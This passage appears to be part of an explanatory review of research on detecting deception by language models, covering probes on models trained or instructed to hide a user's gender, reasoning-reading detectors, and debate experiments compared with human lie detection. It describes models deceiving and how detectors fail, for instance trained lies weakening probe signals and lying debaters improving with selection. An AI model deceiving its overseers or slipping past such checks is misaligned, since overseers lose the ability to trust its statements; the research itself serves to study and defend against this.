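When Cooney and colleagues instructed models to conceal the user's gender, instead of training them to, the "Did you lie?" probe was 85% accurate. This suggests that training had weakened the signal the probe relied on. That is a serious problem for catching dangerous models, because they would probably have learned to deceive during training rather than been instructed to lie. All four methods worked better on instructed lies with more capable models, but the researchers don't know whether the same is true of trained lies.

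The fourth method had another AI system read the model's written reasoning as well as its statement. It was 82% accurate on the trained models, but the researchers had picked examples in which the reasoning openly mentioned the secret, because they needed some proof that the model believed the opposite of what it claimed. Any such test is therefore biased towards lies that people already know how to detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful alongside other checks.

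### Human weaknesses and their counterparts in models

Human liars risk being contradicted by evidence, and of their weaknesses, this one has the best-tested counterpart in AI systems. A verified quotation from a story exposes a false claim about it, whether a person or a language model made the claim. This works even when the speaker shows no sign of effort or nerves.

Questions that test a speaker's memory carry over less well to debates. Unlike a suspect asked about a room he has never seen, a lying debater in the QuALITY experiments has read the same story as the honest one and can answer questions about it just as easily. A liar may still find it hard to keep an invented account consistent, and the cross-examination rule tries to exploit this. Barnes and colleagues tried the rule with people standing in for AI systems, so it has only some informal support.

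Human liars in the debate experiments showed at least one sign of effort. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so they hid the speeches until both debaters had finished. AI debaters are less convincing when they defend a wrong answer, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that they are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. Lying is harder for them in the sense that it succeeds less often. But Khan and colleagues point out that their models had training that encourages honesty, and selecting the most persuasive arguments improved the lying consultants most, so this handicap may disappear with practice. None of these experiments gave a model a second task while it lied, which would be the direct counterpart of the cognitive load experiments with people.

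This research has not tested whether models have anything like nervousness. The probes detect whatever pattern of activity distinguished lies from truths in their training examples, and that pattern need not resemble fear to explain the results. The usual ways interviewers unsettle a suspect, such as making an accusation or staying silent for a long time, therefore have no established use against a model.
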